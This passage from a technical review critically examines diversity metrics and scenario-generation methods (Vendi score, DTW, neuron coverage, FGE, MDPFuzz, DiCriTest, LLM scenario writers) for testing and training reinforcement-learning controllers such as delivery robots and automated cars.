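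Each metric needs a description of every episode and a rule for comparing two descriptions. The description can cover the layout before the robot moves, the path the robot takes, the actions it chooses or the activity inside its neural network. The same 10,000 episodes may look varied under one description and nearly identical under another.

### Average distance between scenarios

The simplest metric uses the scenario parameters, such as aisle width and obstacle position. The assessor rescales each parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that the choice of units does not affect the result, and calculates a distance *d* for every pair of scenarios. The score for *n* scenarios is the average:

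$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

Duplicating a scenario can raise the average distance, because the copy repeats all the original's distances to other scenarios and adds only one pair with a distance of zero. Suppose only the obstacle's position varies, from 0 at the left shelf to 1 at the right shelf. A hundred evenly spaced positions have an average distance of 0.34. Fifty copies of position 0 and 50 of position 1 have an average of 0.51, although the robot meets only two layouts.

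Friedman and Dieng (2022) show in *The Vendi Score* that average dissimilarity also becomes less sensitive as the number of distinct kinds grows. If all kinds of scenario are equally common and completely different, two random picks differ 99% of the time with 100 kinds and 99.9% of the time with 1,000.

The average also ignores links between features. Suppose the distance between two scenarios is 0 if the obstacle has the same colour and position in both, 0.5 if only one of these matches and 1 if neither does. One log contains 50 red obstacles on the left and 50 blue ones on the right. Another contains all four combinations of colour and position, 25 times each. Both logs have an average distance of 0.505, but in the first, obstacles of the same colour are always in the same position, and this kind of link can lead to goal misgeneralization.

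Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity metrics on collections of 10,000 items. They built series of five collections that differed in only one property: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread among them, or how different the categories were. They then checked whether each metric ranked the five collections in the right order. Average pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the correct order was about half as high on sentences from Wikipedia, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

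The test did not include driving scenarios, and its results for average distance changed when a different program turned the sentences into numbers. Average distance may therefore perform better or worse on scenario parameters. The weaknesses in the examples above come from the arithmetic, so they apply to any data.

### Distance between trajectories

To compare what happened in two episodes, an assessor can use their trajectories, the positions and speeds over time. A comparison second by second exaggerates the difference if the robot did the same thing slightly later in one of them. *Dynamic time warping* (DTW) avoids this by stretching the two recordings until they match as well as possible, while keeping events in order. If *c*(*i*, *j*) is the difference between moment *i* of one recording and moment *j* of the other, the lowest total difference up to those moments is

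$$D(i,j)=c(i,j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The three options advance the first recording, the second, or both. The distance between the recordings is the value of *D* at the end of both.

Suppose the robot's distance to a person over five seconds is 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 metres in one episode, and 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres in another. Compared second by second, the distances differ by a total of three metres. DTW matches each value with an equal one and gives a distance of zero, the same as for an exact duplicate. This helps an assessor find near-identical episodes, but it is misleading when the hazard depends on timing, because a one-second delay can decide whether the robot hits a person crossing the aisle.

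Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, used dynamic time warping (DTW) to compare two programs that generate driving tests. Each program controlled the behaviour of two vehicles around an automated car in a simulator. For every pair of vehicles, the researchers tracked the relative position, rotation, velocity, acceleration and angular velocity. Their diversity score was the average DTW distance between episodes.

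Since this is another average over pairs, many copies of two extreme trajectories can score higher than an even spread. The score also depends on how the tested car drives. A car that swerves erratically produces more varied trajectories than one that drives well, even if the other vehicles behave identically. Trajectory scores from different controllers therefore do not show which controller faced more varied tests.

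### Distance between action sequences

Wu and colleagues also compared the sequences of actions in their tests. Each test had five steps, and at each step the generator chose one of 12 actions, such as making the first vehicle brake hard. These are the actions of the test generator, not of the tested car. The *Hamming distance* between two sequences *a* and *b* is the number of steps at which they differ:

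$$d_H(a,b)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[a_t\neq b_t]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two actions at step *t* differ and 0 if they match. With five steps, the distance runs from 0 to 5.

Wu and colleagues averaged this distance in two ways. The first average counts each unique sequence once, and the second counts every episode, including duplicates. If 99 of 100 episodes use the same sequence and the last one differs from it at every step, the first average is 5, the highest possible value, and the second is only 0.1. An assessor who saw only the first average would think this repetitive log was as varied as possible.

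Hamming distance exaggerates differences in timing, which is the opposite of DTW's problem. If two five-step sequences both alternate between left and right lane changes, but one starts with a left and the other with a right, they differ at every step. Hamming distance also gives every change of action the same weight. Replacing one "keep lane" with "emergency braking" adds only 1 to the distance, although that change may cause a crash.

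### Geometric diversity

Other metrics start from a table of similarities. For *n* episodes, the *similarity matrix* *K* has *n* rows and *n* columns, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the similarity of episodes *i* and *j*, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. *Geometric diversity* is the determinant of this matrix:

$$G=\det K$$

If each episode's list of features is treated as an arrow in space, the determinant is the square of the volume the arrows span. This volume is large when the arrows point in very different directions and shrinks toward zero as they become parallel. For two episodes with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 1 if they are unrelated, 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9, and 0 if they are identical.

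Friedman and Dieng point out that a single duplicate reduces the determinant to zero. A log with 9,999 different episodes and one duplicate therefore scores the same as 10,000 copies of one episode. The determinant is useful for choosing a small set of tests without repeats, but not for describing a training log.

The determinant can be zero even without duplicates. If each episode is described by a list of ten numbers and the similarities are dot products of these lists, any set of more than ten episodes scores zero, because at most ten such lists can be linearly independent. A developer can avoid this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, but the score then depends on the constant.

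Su and colleagues tested the logarithm of a determinant as a measure of diversity. When it ranked simulated collections by how different their categories were, its correlation with the correct order was 1.00, but on Wikipedia sentences the correlation fell to 0.24.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng designed the *Vendi score* to measure the effective number of different items in a collection. It uses the same similarity matrix, divided by *n*, and takes its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These are never negative and add up to 1. If the log consists of groups of identical episodes that have nothing in common with the other groups, each group contributes one eigenvalue equal to its share of the log. All the other eigenvalues are zero. The score is the exponential of their entropy, which measures how evenly the total of 1 is spread:

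$$VS=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Zero eigenvalues add nothing to the sum. Suppose a log has 90 copies of one episode and 10 copies of an unrelated one. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is

$$\exp(-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1)=\exp(0.325)\approx 1.38$$

With 50 copies of each of the two episodes, the score is exactly 2. A duplicate adds no new kind of episode, but it can change the score by changing each episode's share of the log. When one episode is more common than the other, another copy of it lowers the score slightly, and another copy of the rarer one raises it. Copying the whole log leaves the score unchanged because the shares stay the same.

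The table compares three metrics on logs of 100 episodes in which any two different episodes are completely unrelated.

| Log | Average dissimilarity | Determinant | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of one episode | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90 copies of one, 10 of another | 0.18 | 0 | 1.38 |
| 50 copies each of two | 0.51 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 copies each of ten | 0.91 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 copies each of 50 | 0.99 | 0 | 50 |
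| 100 different episodes | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The Vendi score also depends on how features are correlated. In the coloured-obstacle example, it is 2 for the log in which colour always predicts position and 2.83 for the log with all four combinations.

A rare episode hardly affects the score. If a log has 9,999 copies of one episode and a single unrelated one, the score is 1.001, even if the single episode is the only one in which a person crosses the aisle. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the metric to a family with an adjustable order *q*:

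$$VS_q=\Bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The original score is the limit as *q* approaches 1. A lower order gives rare groups more weight, so the log with 90 and 10 copies scores 1.90 at *q* = 0.1 and 1.22 at *q* = 2. But a very low order also magnifies trivial differences. At *q* = 0, the score counts every eigenvalue above zero, so a little sensor noise could make 10,000 replays of one layout look like 10,000 different episodes.

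The choice of similarity function can matter more than the order. Suppose two layouts are identical except that the obstacle is ten centimetres further left in one. A common similarity function is exp(−*d*²/2*ℓ*²), where *d* is the distance and *ℓ* is a scale that the assessor chooses. The Vendi score is 2 with a scale of one centimetre, which treats the layouts as unrelated, but 1.02 with a scale of one metre. An assessor should therefore fix the scale before seeing the scores, preferably by checking how far an obstacle must move to change the robot's outcome.

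On the Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi score had an average correlation of 0.77 with the correct order. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the items and measures its structure, was the best metric in the test at 0.88. Su and colleagues recommend it as the best single choice, followed by the Vendi score. In reinforcement learning, *VendiRL* (2025) uses the Vendi score to measure the diversity of the skills an agent learns.

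The sample size in the zero-failure bound is the number of independent draws from the operational profile, so an assessor should not replace it with the effective number of different episodes. Suppose 100 random draws from the profile consist of 90 nearly identical ordinary aisles and ten nearly identical blocked goals. The Vendi score is only about 1.4, but the draws are still independent, and if none of them fails, the pfs is limited to about 3%. If an assessor instead picked 100 unrelated layouts by hand, the score would be 100, but a run without failures would not bound the pfs, because the mix of layouts need not match real use.

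### States and actions the policy has visited

A varied set of layouts is of limited use if the robot stays in the same small part of each one. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure how much of the state space an agent visits in training. The algorithm collects the states from a fixed number of episodes and uses a method called t-SNE to place them on a flat map, with similar states close together. It then lays a grid over the map:

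$$\text{APC}=\frac{\text{occupied cells}}{\text{all cells}}$$

APC stands for Approximate Pseudo-Coverage. The algorithm then repeats the process with the next batch of episodes and adds the newly occupied cells to the count.

A duplicate episode visits the same states, so it should not raise the score. However, t-SNE draws a new map for each batch and may place the same state somewhere else, so repeated episodes can fill new cells. The grid extends only as far as the states in the data, so a robot that never leaves one aisle could fill most of its own map and get a high score. Kusari uses the term "pseudo-coverage" because a higher score is better but does not correspond to a known share of all possible states.

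Kusari tried the metric on a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Gaps remained on the map even after 600 episodes. In a second version, some episodes started from unexplored states and others from slight variations of the best-scoring starting states. Over 50 runs, the second version had 19.5% higher coverage and 42.3% higher reward per episode after 1,000 episodes. Wider coverage may have caused the higher reward, but the changed starting states could also have caused it, since some were variations of those from which the agent already scored best. The comparison also did not test the agents in new scenarios.

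Kusari's metric counts states but not actions, so it would not show that a robot has never tried turning right at a pillar. Steier describes three diagnostics based on states and actions together. They are for a developer who has data from one policy and wants to know whether the data are good enough to train or evaluate another.

The first diagnostic gives each state–action pair in the data a weight *w*, which is how often the new policy would visit that pair divided by how often the old policy did. The weights then determine a sample size:

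$$\text{ESS}_w=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the new policy would visit only 100 of 1,000 recorded pairs, and all 100 have the same weight, the result is 100. Steier calls this an effective sample size, but it differs from the one based on the intraclass correlation. The weighted version measures how well the data match the new policy, not whether the recorded pairs are independent. If the developer copies the whole log ten times, the weighted version rises from 100 to 1,000. The version based on the intraclass correlation would not change, because the copies contain no new information.

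The second diagnostic is the *leverage score*, which shows how much an estimate depends on a single data point. If *x* is the list of features for one state–action pair, *X* is the table of all these lists and λ is a small positive constant, the score is

$$\tau=x^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x$$

A high score means the data contain few similar points. If every state–action pair has its own feature, a pair's score after *m* visits is 1/(*m* + λ). With λ = 1, it falls from 0.5 after one visit to 0.1 after nine, even if all nine visits come from replays of the same episode. The third diagnostic is a heat map of the visited states and actions. Dark areas on the map show where the new policy would go but the old one rarely did.

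Steier illustrates these checks with a worked example, not an experiment, and provides no data or code for it. An agent that moves at random on a ten-by-ten grid produces 5,000 episodes, and an algorithm uses them to train a new policy. The weighted sample size is only 74, well below the minimum of 200 that Steier suggests as a practical default without a sharp theoretical basis. The new policy then plays 200 more episodes, with some random actions to explore poorly covered areas, and the weighted sample size rises to 312. Steier writes that it tripled, but 312 is about four times 74. The example shows how 5,000 episodes could contain little evidence about a particular policy, but not how much targeted data would help in practice.

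### When scenarios vary but behaviour does not

Episodes can differ greatly in scenario but little in behaviour, or the reverse. If 10,000 layouts differ in wall colour, lighting and shelf contents, but the aisle is always clear, the robot drives straight ahead every time. The distances between scenario parameters are then large, while the distances between trajectories are almost zero. Conversely, trajectories can differ within a single layout if sensor noise sometimes sends the robot to the left of a pillar and sometimes to the right.

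*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) compares methods for generating collisions in driving simulations. One method, ChatScene, varied the wording of its scenarios, but different wordings often produced similar behaviour in the simulator. Its scenarios were moderately novel by the paper's measure, yet the collisions they caused fell into few distinct groups.

Some differences between scenarios don't affect the tested vehicle. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car in the opposite lane that doesn't influence what the tested vehicle does. Moving that car would increase the distance between scenario parameters without changing the test. The paper's method instead builds a graph of which scenes and actions lead to which safety violations, and measures how much a new test differs from earlier ones in these links.

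Another approach is to select the features that matter before measuring distances. In *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, Neelofar and Aleti (2022) described one set of driving tests with 61 features, such as rain intensity and the speed of the nearest obstacle. They then looked for the features that best separated safe outcomes from unsafe ones. Programs predicted test outcomes much better from the selected features than from randomly chosen ones.

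A distance based only on these features would ignore much irrelevant variation. But the choice of features depends on the failures that have already occurred. If no test has included a blue crate, colour will seem irrelevant, and a test with a blue crate will score as a near-copy of one with a red crate. The assessor should therefore keep a second score that includes all the parameters.

Behaviour scores need just as much care, because varied behaviour is not always good. An untrained robot that moves almost at random has highly varied trajectories, while a well-trained one may take the same sensible route through many layouts.

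### Neuron coverage

It is also possible to compare episodes by what happens inside the controller. *Neuron coverage* treats a neuron, one of the small computing units in a neural network, as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input:

$$\text{NC}=\frac{\text{neurons above the threshold at least once}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

A duplicate activates the same neurons, so it leaves the score unchanged. A related measure, *surprise adequacy*, is how much the network's response to an input differs from its responses to the training data. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found a few studies that used these two measures to assess the diversity of generated scenarios.

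Researchers disagree about whether neuron coverage is a useful measure. *DeepQTest* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023) says that researchers introduced it to measure how much of a network's learned behaviour a set of tests exercises, then used it to guide the search for inputs that cause errors. The paper also reports a dispute over whether neuron coverage is meaningful for the networks in real automated vehicles. Lu, Yue and colleagues themselves object that such methods have limitations when a vehicle has several networks, because the methods target only one.

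Neuron coverage can reach its maximum too early. Suppose each input activates each neuron with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. After 20 inputs, about 99.9% of the neurons are covered, even if all 20 show ordinary aisles. Neuron coverage also does not measure combinations. A network might fail only when two particular neurons are active together, and a set of tests can activate each of them separately without revealing the fault. Raising the threshold makes full coverage harder to reach, but such faults can still be missed.

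### Whether higher scores predict more faults

A diversity score is most useful if test sets with higher scores also find more faults. Many studies cannot show this, because they measure diversity among the failures they found. Testers cannot use such a score to choose tests, since they can calculate it only after finding the failures. It is still worth measuring. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) notes that two failing scenes may differ only in the angle of a piece of luggage, so a simple count of failures can exaggerate what the tests found.

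*Dynasto* (2026) removes duplicate failures and groups the rest into clusters by similarity. Its method for testing automated driving found up to 70% more clusters than the methods it was compared with. However, an evolutionary search for the starting conditions did not find significantly more clusters than random sampling. The number of clusters depends on how similar failures must be to share a cluster, so cluster counts from different studies are not comparable.

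The comparison by Wu and colleagues comes closer to a test of prediction. One of their generators combined two objectives, such as causing a near-collision and causing jerky driving, into a single reward. The other kept the two objectives separate, and it produced clearly more diverse tests by the DTW and Hamming scores. Its advantage in finding problems was much smaller:

| Share of episodes | Less diverse generator | More diverse generator |
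|---|---|---|
| Violated a given requirement | 56.1% | 59.5% |
| Violated both requirements | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Ended in a collision | 43.8% | 45.2% |

The difference in collisions was not statistically significant, and the violations from the less diverse generator were slightly more severe. The averages also combine very different results for different pairs of objectives. With the more diverse generator, the odds of a collision were 13 times as high when the objectives were jerky driving and a mismatch with the speed of traffic, but only half as high when they were a short time to collision and jerky driving. Yet the more diverse generator scored higher on diversity in both cases.

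These results suggest that a diversity score is a poor guide to how often tests will cause collisions. They are weaker evidence of how many different faults the tests will find, because Wu and colleagues counted each violation and collision separately, even when several were nearly identical. The two generators also learned in different ways, so diversity was not the only difference between them.

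ChatScene's results are further evidence that novel scenarios do not necessarily produce many kinds of failure, though they come from a single method. Grid coverage also predicted faults only weakly in Hawkins and Alexander's experiments.

There is even less evidence on whether higher diversity scores in training lead to better performance in new scenarios. More varied partners and opponents helped in only two of the four games that McKee and colleagues tried. Su and colleagues cite studies in which more diverse text improved language models, but they warn that a metric that correlates with later performance may reflect something about the data other than diversity. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds that research on language-model agents has neglected how to evaluate the diversity of training environments.

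A developer can test a diversity score on their own system with little effort. They could run an earlier version of the delivery robot in 10,000 layouts and sort its failures by cause. They would then draw several hundred sets of 100 layouts, some at random and some chosen for high or low diversity, and check whether sets with higher scores contain a greater number of different causes. All the sets must be the same size, because larger sets tend to have both higher Vendi scores and more failures. If the score predicts no better than chance, using it to choose tests is a waste of effort. If it predicts well, the developer should repeat the check after retraining, because the new version may fail for different reasons.

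## Generating new training and test scenarios

A developer whose delivery robot has encountered too few kinds of layout needs a way to produce new ones. Most scenario generators repeatedly draw candidate scenarios, run the controller in them, score the results and keep some scenarios as starting points for the next round. In training, the score should favour scenarios from which the controller can still learn. In testing, the controller no longer changes, and the score usually favours scenarios in which it fails.

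### Domain randomization

The simplest way to generate scenarios is *domain randomization*, which Tobin and colleagues described in 2017. Before each episode, the simulator draws random parameters, and in the basic form it draws each one independently. For the delivery robot, these could be the aisle width, the floor's friction, the lighting and the colour of the obstacle. After the episode, the simulator discards the layout without scoring it.

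Independent draws are easy to program, and the developer knows exactly which distribution the layouts come from. But that distribution may not resemble real use. If people in the warehouse mostly cross in wide aisles, independent draws will put just as many people in narrow ones.

Rare, difficult conditions cause a bigger problem. A type of layout with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears only about 100 times in a million episodes, and a difficult type may need far more practice than that. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a chain of choices in which one wrong action ends the episode. An agent that chooses correctly half the time completes a chain of two choices in a quarter of its attempts, but a chain of ten in only 1 of 1,024. Policy updates also become more erratic as the chain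 gets longer. The agent therefore learns the longest chain most slowly if every chain gets the same number of episodes.

One alternative is to always train in the worst conditions. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) does this by training an opponent that tries to make the controller fail. If the opponent can choose an impossible condition, such as an icy road at a speed from which no car could stop, every policy fails equally and the controller learns nothing. In a version tested by So and colleagues, the opponent chose the starting conditions. This version was the second-best method in three of five tasks at solving conditions that domain randomization had missed, but it was consistently the worst at retaining those that domain randomization had solved.

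### Choosing levels by estimated regret

*Unsupervised environment design* is a family of methods that adapt the training levels to the current policy. Many of them choose levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's result and the best result any policy could achieve. Regret is zero on impossible levels, because no policy could do better, and on levels the agent has mastered, so training on high-regret levels should avoid both.

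The difficulty is that nobody knows the best achievable result in a new level. So and colleagues describe four methods that use different substitutes for it:

| Method | Score that guides the choice | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED (2020) | Reward of a second agent minus reward of the first | Both agents fail in a hard level, so the score is zero |
| FARR (2022) | Reward of a policy trained specially for that level, minus the agent's reward | Training is expensive and may not find the solution |
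| ACCEL (2022) | How far rewards exceed the network's own predictions | Poor predictions can give high scores to solved levels |
| SFL (2024) | *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate | A solvable level that the agent has never solved scores zero |

ACCEL also creates new levels by making small changes to its highest-scoring ones. Rutherford and colleagues, who proposed SFL, found that ACCEL's score does not reliably identify the levels at the limit of the agent's ability. SFL replaces regret with a measure that is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. But if the delivery robot passes a narrow gap in 1% of attempts, it has an 82% chance of failing all of its first 20, and SFL would then treat the gap as impossible.

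These criticisms apply to the estimates of regret, not to the use of regret itself, which usually helped in the maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The tasks studied by So and colleagues are harder for such methods because the agent's only reward signal is a penalty for failing, so a near success looks the same as a complete failure.

Other methods favour novelty or uncertainty. VDS trains several networks to predict the agent's reward and selects conditions where their predictions disagree. PLR (prioritized level replay) replays levels with a high estimated learning value and gives some extra weight to levels not used recently. So and colleagues also added a novelty bonus, called random network distillation, to domain randomization, giving the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This helped slightly with difficult conditions, but less than the best existing methods.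 A state can be unfamiliar without being difficult, so a novelty bonus can lead a robot to seek out new wall colours as readily as narrow gaps.

### Feasibility-guided exploration

So and colleagues propose *feasibility-guided exploration* (FGE), which keeps a record of the conditions the agent has survived. They assume deterministic dynamics, so one safe episode proves that a condition is solvable. A failure proves much less, because a better policy might have survived. The algorithm repeats five steps:

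1. Draw starting conditions for a batch of episodes. By default, 2% come from the original distribution, 88% from conditions that a classifier does not yet recognise as solvable, and 10% from a rehearsal list.
2. Run the policy in these conditions and update it.
3. Add every condition in which the agent stayed safe to a list of solved conditions.
4. Retrain the classifier on a mixture of solved conditions and recent episodes.
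5. Find a solved condition in which the current policy is likely to fail, and add it to the rehearsal list.

The classifier estimates the following quantity for a condition θ:

$$q(\theta)=\frac{\alpha\,p_S(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,s(\theta)\,\rho(\theta)}{\alpha\,p_S(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,\rho(\theta)}$$

Here *p*_S is the density of θ in the list of solved conditions, ρ is its density in recent episodes, and *s* is the current policy's chance of staying safe. The weight α is 0.5 by default, and the classifier counts a condition as solvable if *q* is at least 0.5. Suppose the agent once solved a condition but now succeeds in only 20% of attempts. If the two densities are equal, *q* is 0.6, so the condition still counts as solvable and can return from the rehearsal list for more practice.

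If the agent has never solved a condition, *q* is zero whether the condition is difficult or impossible, so the exploration step wastes some episodes on impossible conditions. In one of So and colleagues' test games, 90% of the starting positions are easy, 9.99% are impossible and only 0.01% are difficult but solvable. Once the agent has mastered the easy ones, about 0.09% of FGE's episodes would start from a difficult position. That is nine times the share under random sampling, but nearly all the other exploration episodes would start from impossible positions.

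The main experiments compared FGE with domain randomization and seven other methods on five tasks, which included simulated robots, a car and an aircraft. To measure the gain over domain randomization, So and colleagues calculated the share of conditions each method solved among those that domain randomization never solved but at least one other method did. FGE had the highest share in every task. Overall, it covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than the best existing method.

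The distribution of training episodes helps explain this result. In one task, a hopping robot starts above two platforms with a small gap between them. After the robot had learned to stay safe everywhere else, FGE focused a third of its episodes on the gap, and the robot eventually learned to recover there. VDS did not concentrate on the gap, and its robot never became safe there. Removing the exploration step greatly reduced FGE's coverage in the car task. Removing the rehearsal list made training unstable, and the agent failed in more of the conditions that domain randomization could solve.

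The measured gain does not translate directly into a lower pfs. Solving every difficult position in the test game would improve the success rate under its original distribution by only 0.01 percentage points. The scores also leave out any condition that no method solved, so FGE's near-perfect coverage does not mean it solved nearly everything solvable. The results come from three training runs per method. With sensor noise, a single safe episode might also be luck. Random dynamics would be harder for FGE to handle than for domain randomization, as So and colleagues acknowledge.

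### Searching for failures

After training, a generator can search for scenarios in which the controller fails. A common approach is *fuzzing*, in which a program makes many small changes to test inputs. MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang published in 2022, applies fuzzing to controllers that make a sequence of decisions. It keeps a collection of scenarios and uses two criteria to select which one to change. *Sensitivity* is how much a small change to the scenario alters the controller's reward. *Freshness* is how unlikely the scenario's trajectory is under a statistical model of earlier trajectories.

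Repeatedly changing one scenario can keep the search in a single region of the parameter space. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) therefore switches between two ways of generating tests. It divides the parameter space into grid cells and records the number of tests and the share of failures in each. If recent tests have found enough failures, it makes small changes to scenarios with high sensitivity. If the failure rate falls below a threshold, it moves to untested cells, usually ones next to cells with many failures but sometimes ones chosen at random.

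DiCriTest saves the failures it finds. It also saves a scenario without a failure if the controller scored worse than in the original scenario or if its trajectory was unusual. Later rounds can then start from that scenario.

Chu and colleagues compared DiCriTest with MDPFuzz and random testing, using the same number of tests for each method. They did not use random testing on the two driving tasks, in which the simulator restricts where vehicles can start.

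| Task | Tests | Extra failures compared with MDPFuzz | Extra failures compared with random tests | Cells covered: DiCriTest / MDPFuzz / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 100,000 | 22% | 172% | 135 / 98 / 303 |
| Several agents navigating together | 10,000 | 31% | 114% | 645 / 473 / 783 |
| Two-legged walking | 1,000 | 20% | 37% | 151 / 123 / 110 |
| Driving, reinforcement learning | 600 | 183% | – | 42 / 9 / – |
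| Driving, imitation learning | 600 | 25% | – | 67 / 14 / – |

The paper's main claim is an average improvement of 56.23% over MDPFuzz. Much of that average comes from one driving task, and the other four gains average about 24%.

In the aircraft task, DiCriTest found 973 failures, which implies that random testing found about 358. Chu and colleagues use the cell counts to describe how widely the failures were spread. Read that way, the counts imply about seven failures per cell for DiCriTest and little more than one for random testing. DiCriTest better suits a developer who wants as many failures as possible in this task, but random testing reached more than twice as many regions of the scenario space.

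The evidence on varied behaviour is less clear. For the driving controller trained by reinforcement learning, Chu and colleagues write that DiCriTest's trajectories were slightly more similar to one another than MDPFuzz's, but in their table DiCriTest's similarity score is about 4,000 times as high as MDPFuzz's.

Their tuning experiment also gives little support to their explanation of how the search works. They varied how often the search looks for untested cells near those with many failures. They expected more random exploration to increase diversity, but the most random setting covered the fewest cells, 98. They chose a setting with 973 failures in 135 cells over one with 820 failures in 150 cells, using a formula that gave the number of failures half the total weight. A tester who cared more about coverage could reasonably choose the other setting.

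### Keeping the hardest test in each group

A search that rewards only difficulty can return many variants of one failure. *Quality-diversity search* avoids this by dividing the possible tests into groups, often called niches, and keeping only the best test in each. A new test competes only with the one already in its niche, so a difficult test cannot displace an easier one of a different kind.

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to select tests that challenge many policies. Each test starts a small computer game from a chosen state, with the game's later random events fixed in advance. The method runs several strong policies in each test and uses the share that fail as the test's difficulty, so 12 failures out of 15 give a difficulty of 0.8. If all 15 fail, the test scores zero because it may be unsolvable. A test's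 niche depends on how much the policies' observations differ and how uncertain their action choices are.

Betten and colleagues selected tests from MDPFuzz's output using either one policy or 15, then ran 20 separate policies in them. Depending on the game, the average failure rate of these 20 policies was about 5 to 17 percentage points higher in the tests selected using 15 policies than in those selected using one.

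To measure the effect of the niches, they compared the resulting test set with the 2,500 most difficult tests. In the game *Space Invaders*, the most difficult tests led to only about 2.3 different observations each, compared with 30.9 for the tests from separate niches. Choosing by difficulty alone had evidently produced many near-copies. The niches also increased variety by roughly half in two other games. In the fourth game, *Breakout*, the niches reduced variety slightly, from 14.4 observations per test to 12.2. The two measurements that define the niches may not capture the important differences in that game.

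A policy fails one of these tests if its game ends within ten steps. Such tests are good for finding situations that require an immediate reaction, but they would not detect a wrong turn that leaves a delivery robot blocked a minute later.

### Spreading road users apart

In a simulated town with 372 starting points for vehicles, a car under test and five other vehicles can be placed in about 2.5 quadrillion ways (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *From Particles to Perils*). The paper's scenario generator, PToP, first creates random scenes and selects the one that differs most from its closest match among the earlier tests. It then moves the other road users into more dangerous positions.

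For the second step, PToP uses *Stein variational gradient descent*, which moves a set of points, called particles, towards regions with a high score while keeping them apart. Each particle here is one road user, described by its position and heading relative to the tested car. The direction in which particle *i* moves is

$$\phi(x_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Bigl[k(x_j,x_i)\,\tau\nabla h(x_j)+\beta\nabla_{x_j}k(x_j,x_i)\Bigr]$$

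*N* is the number of particles, and *h* is a neural network's estimate of the danger. The function *k* is larger for particles that are closer together. The first term moves particles towards greater danger, with a strength set by τ, and the second pushes them away from one another. Collisions are too rare to train this network well, so Liang and colleagues also train it on near misses, using the distance between vehicles, their headings and how fast they approach each other. After these adjustments, another program controls the road users during the test.

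The second term separates road users within a scene, not one scene from another. The variety between scenes comes mainly from the initial selection. When Liang and colleagues replaced that selection with a random one, the average distance between failing scenes in one town fell from 0.331 to 0.301, almost the same distance as a genetic algorithm produced.

The experiments compared PToP with three other methods for testing the driving system Apollo in four simulated towns. Each method ran 400 tests per town and repeated them four times. The largest reported improvement in the rate of safety violations, 27.68%, compares PToP with the weakest of the three methods in one town. Compared with the strongest method in each town, the improvement was 10% to 17%. Four of the twelve comparisons of violation rates were not statistically significant. Violations included collisions, but also crossing a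 solid line, running a red light or standing still for more than 15 seconds with a clear route ahead.

### Writing scenarios with language models

Language models can produce scenarios from a written description of the ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) describe one such system, which runs entirely on a laptop, in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. They tested a simulated robot trained by reinforcement learning to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles.

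Hodge and colleagues use two language models to generate scenarios. Qwen writes four at a time as structured text with coordinates for the obstacles and tiles, Nemotron criticises them, and Qwen revises them. Ordinary software then checks the format before the simulator runs each scenario. The researchers added the second model because Qwen tended to confirm its own work when no other model checked it.

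A fixed rule then determines the next request. If the robot has a success score of 45 or lower, crashes more than 24 times, or visits fewer than 75% of the tiles on average, Qwen writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, Qwen has to write scenarios that differ from the recent ones.

Small language models can process only a limited amount of text, so the prompt includes short descriptions of only the most recent scenarios. The model can therefore repeat an older scenario as if it were new. Hodge and colleagues also observe that small models tend to repeat a few themes. They set the temperature, which controls how varied the model's output is, to 0.7 after inspecting sets of eight scenarios, because higher values can lead the model to produce invalid details.

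Hodge and colleagues report that their system produced edge cases and discovered hazards at higher rates than baseline generation techniques. Higher rates help find faults, but they do not show that the faults differ, because the rule is designed to produce similar scenarios whenever the robot does badly. A fair comparison would give each generator the same number of simulator runs and count distinct causes of failure.

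### Impossible scenarios and simulator errors

A generator that searches for failures can easily produce scenarios that no controller could survive. Betten and colleagues checked the failures that MDPFuzz had found, and at least one strong policy could solve 89% of them in *Seaquest*, 74% in *Asterix*, 63% in *Breakout* and only 38% in *Space Invaders*. They suspect that many of the rest are impossible. Without this check, a tester might spend most of their time on *Space Invaders* investigating failures that no improvement to the controller could prevent.

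The check can also discard valid tests, because a scenario that every available controller fails may still be solvable. In most of So and colleagues' tasks, when only one method solved a condition, that method was almost always FGE. A filter based on the older methods would have rejected those conditions as impossible.

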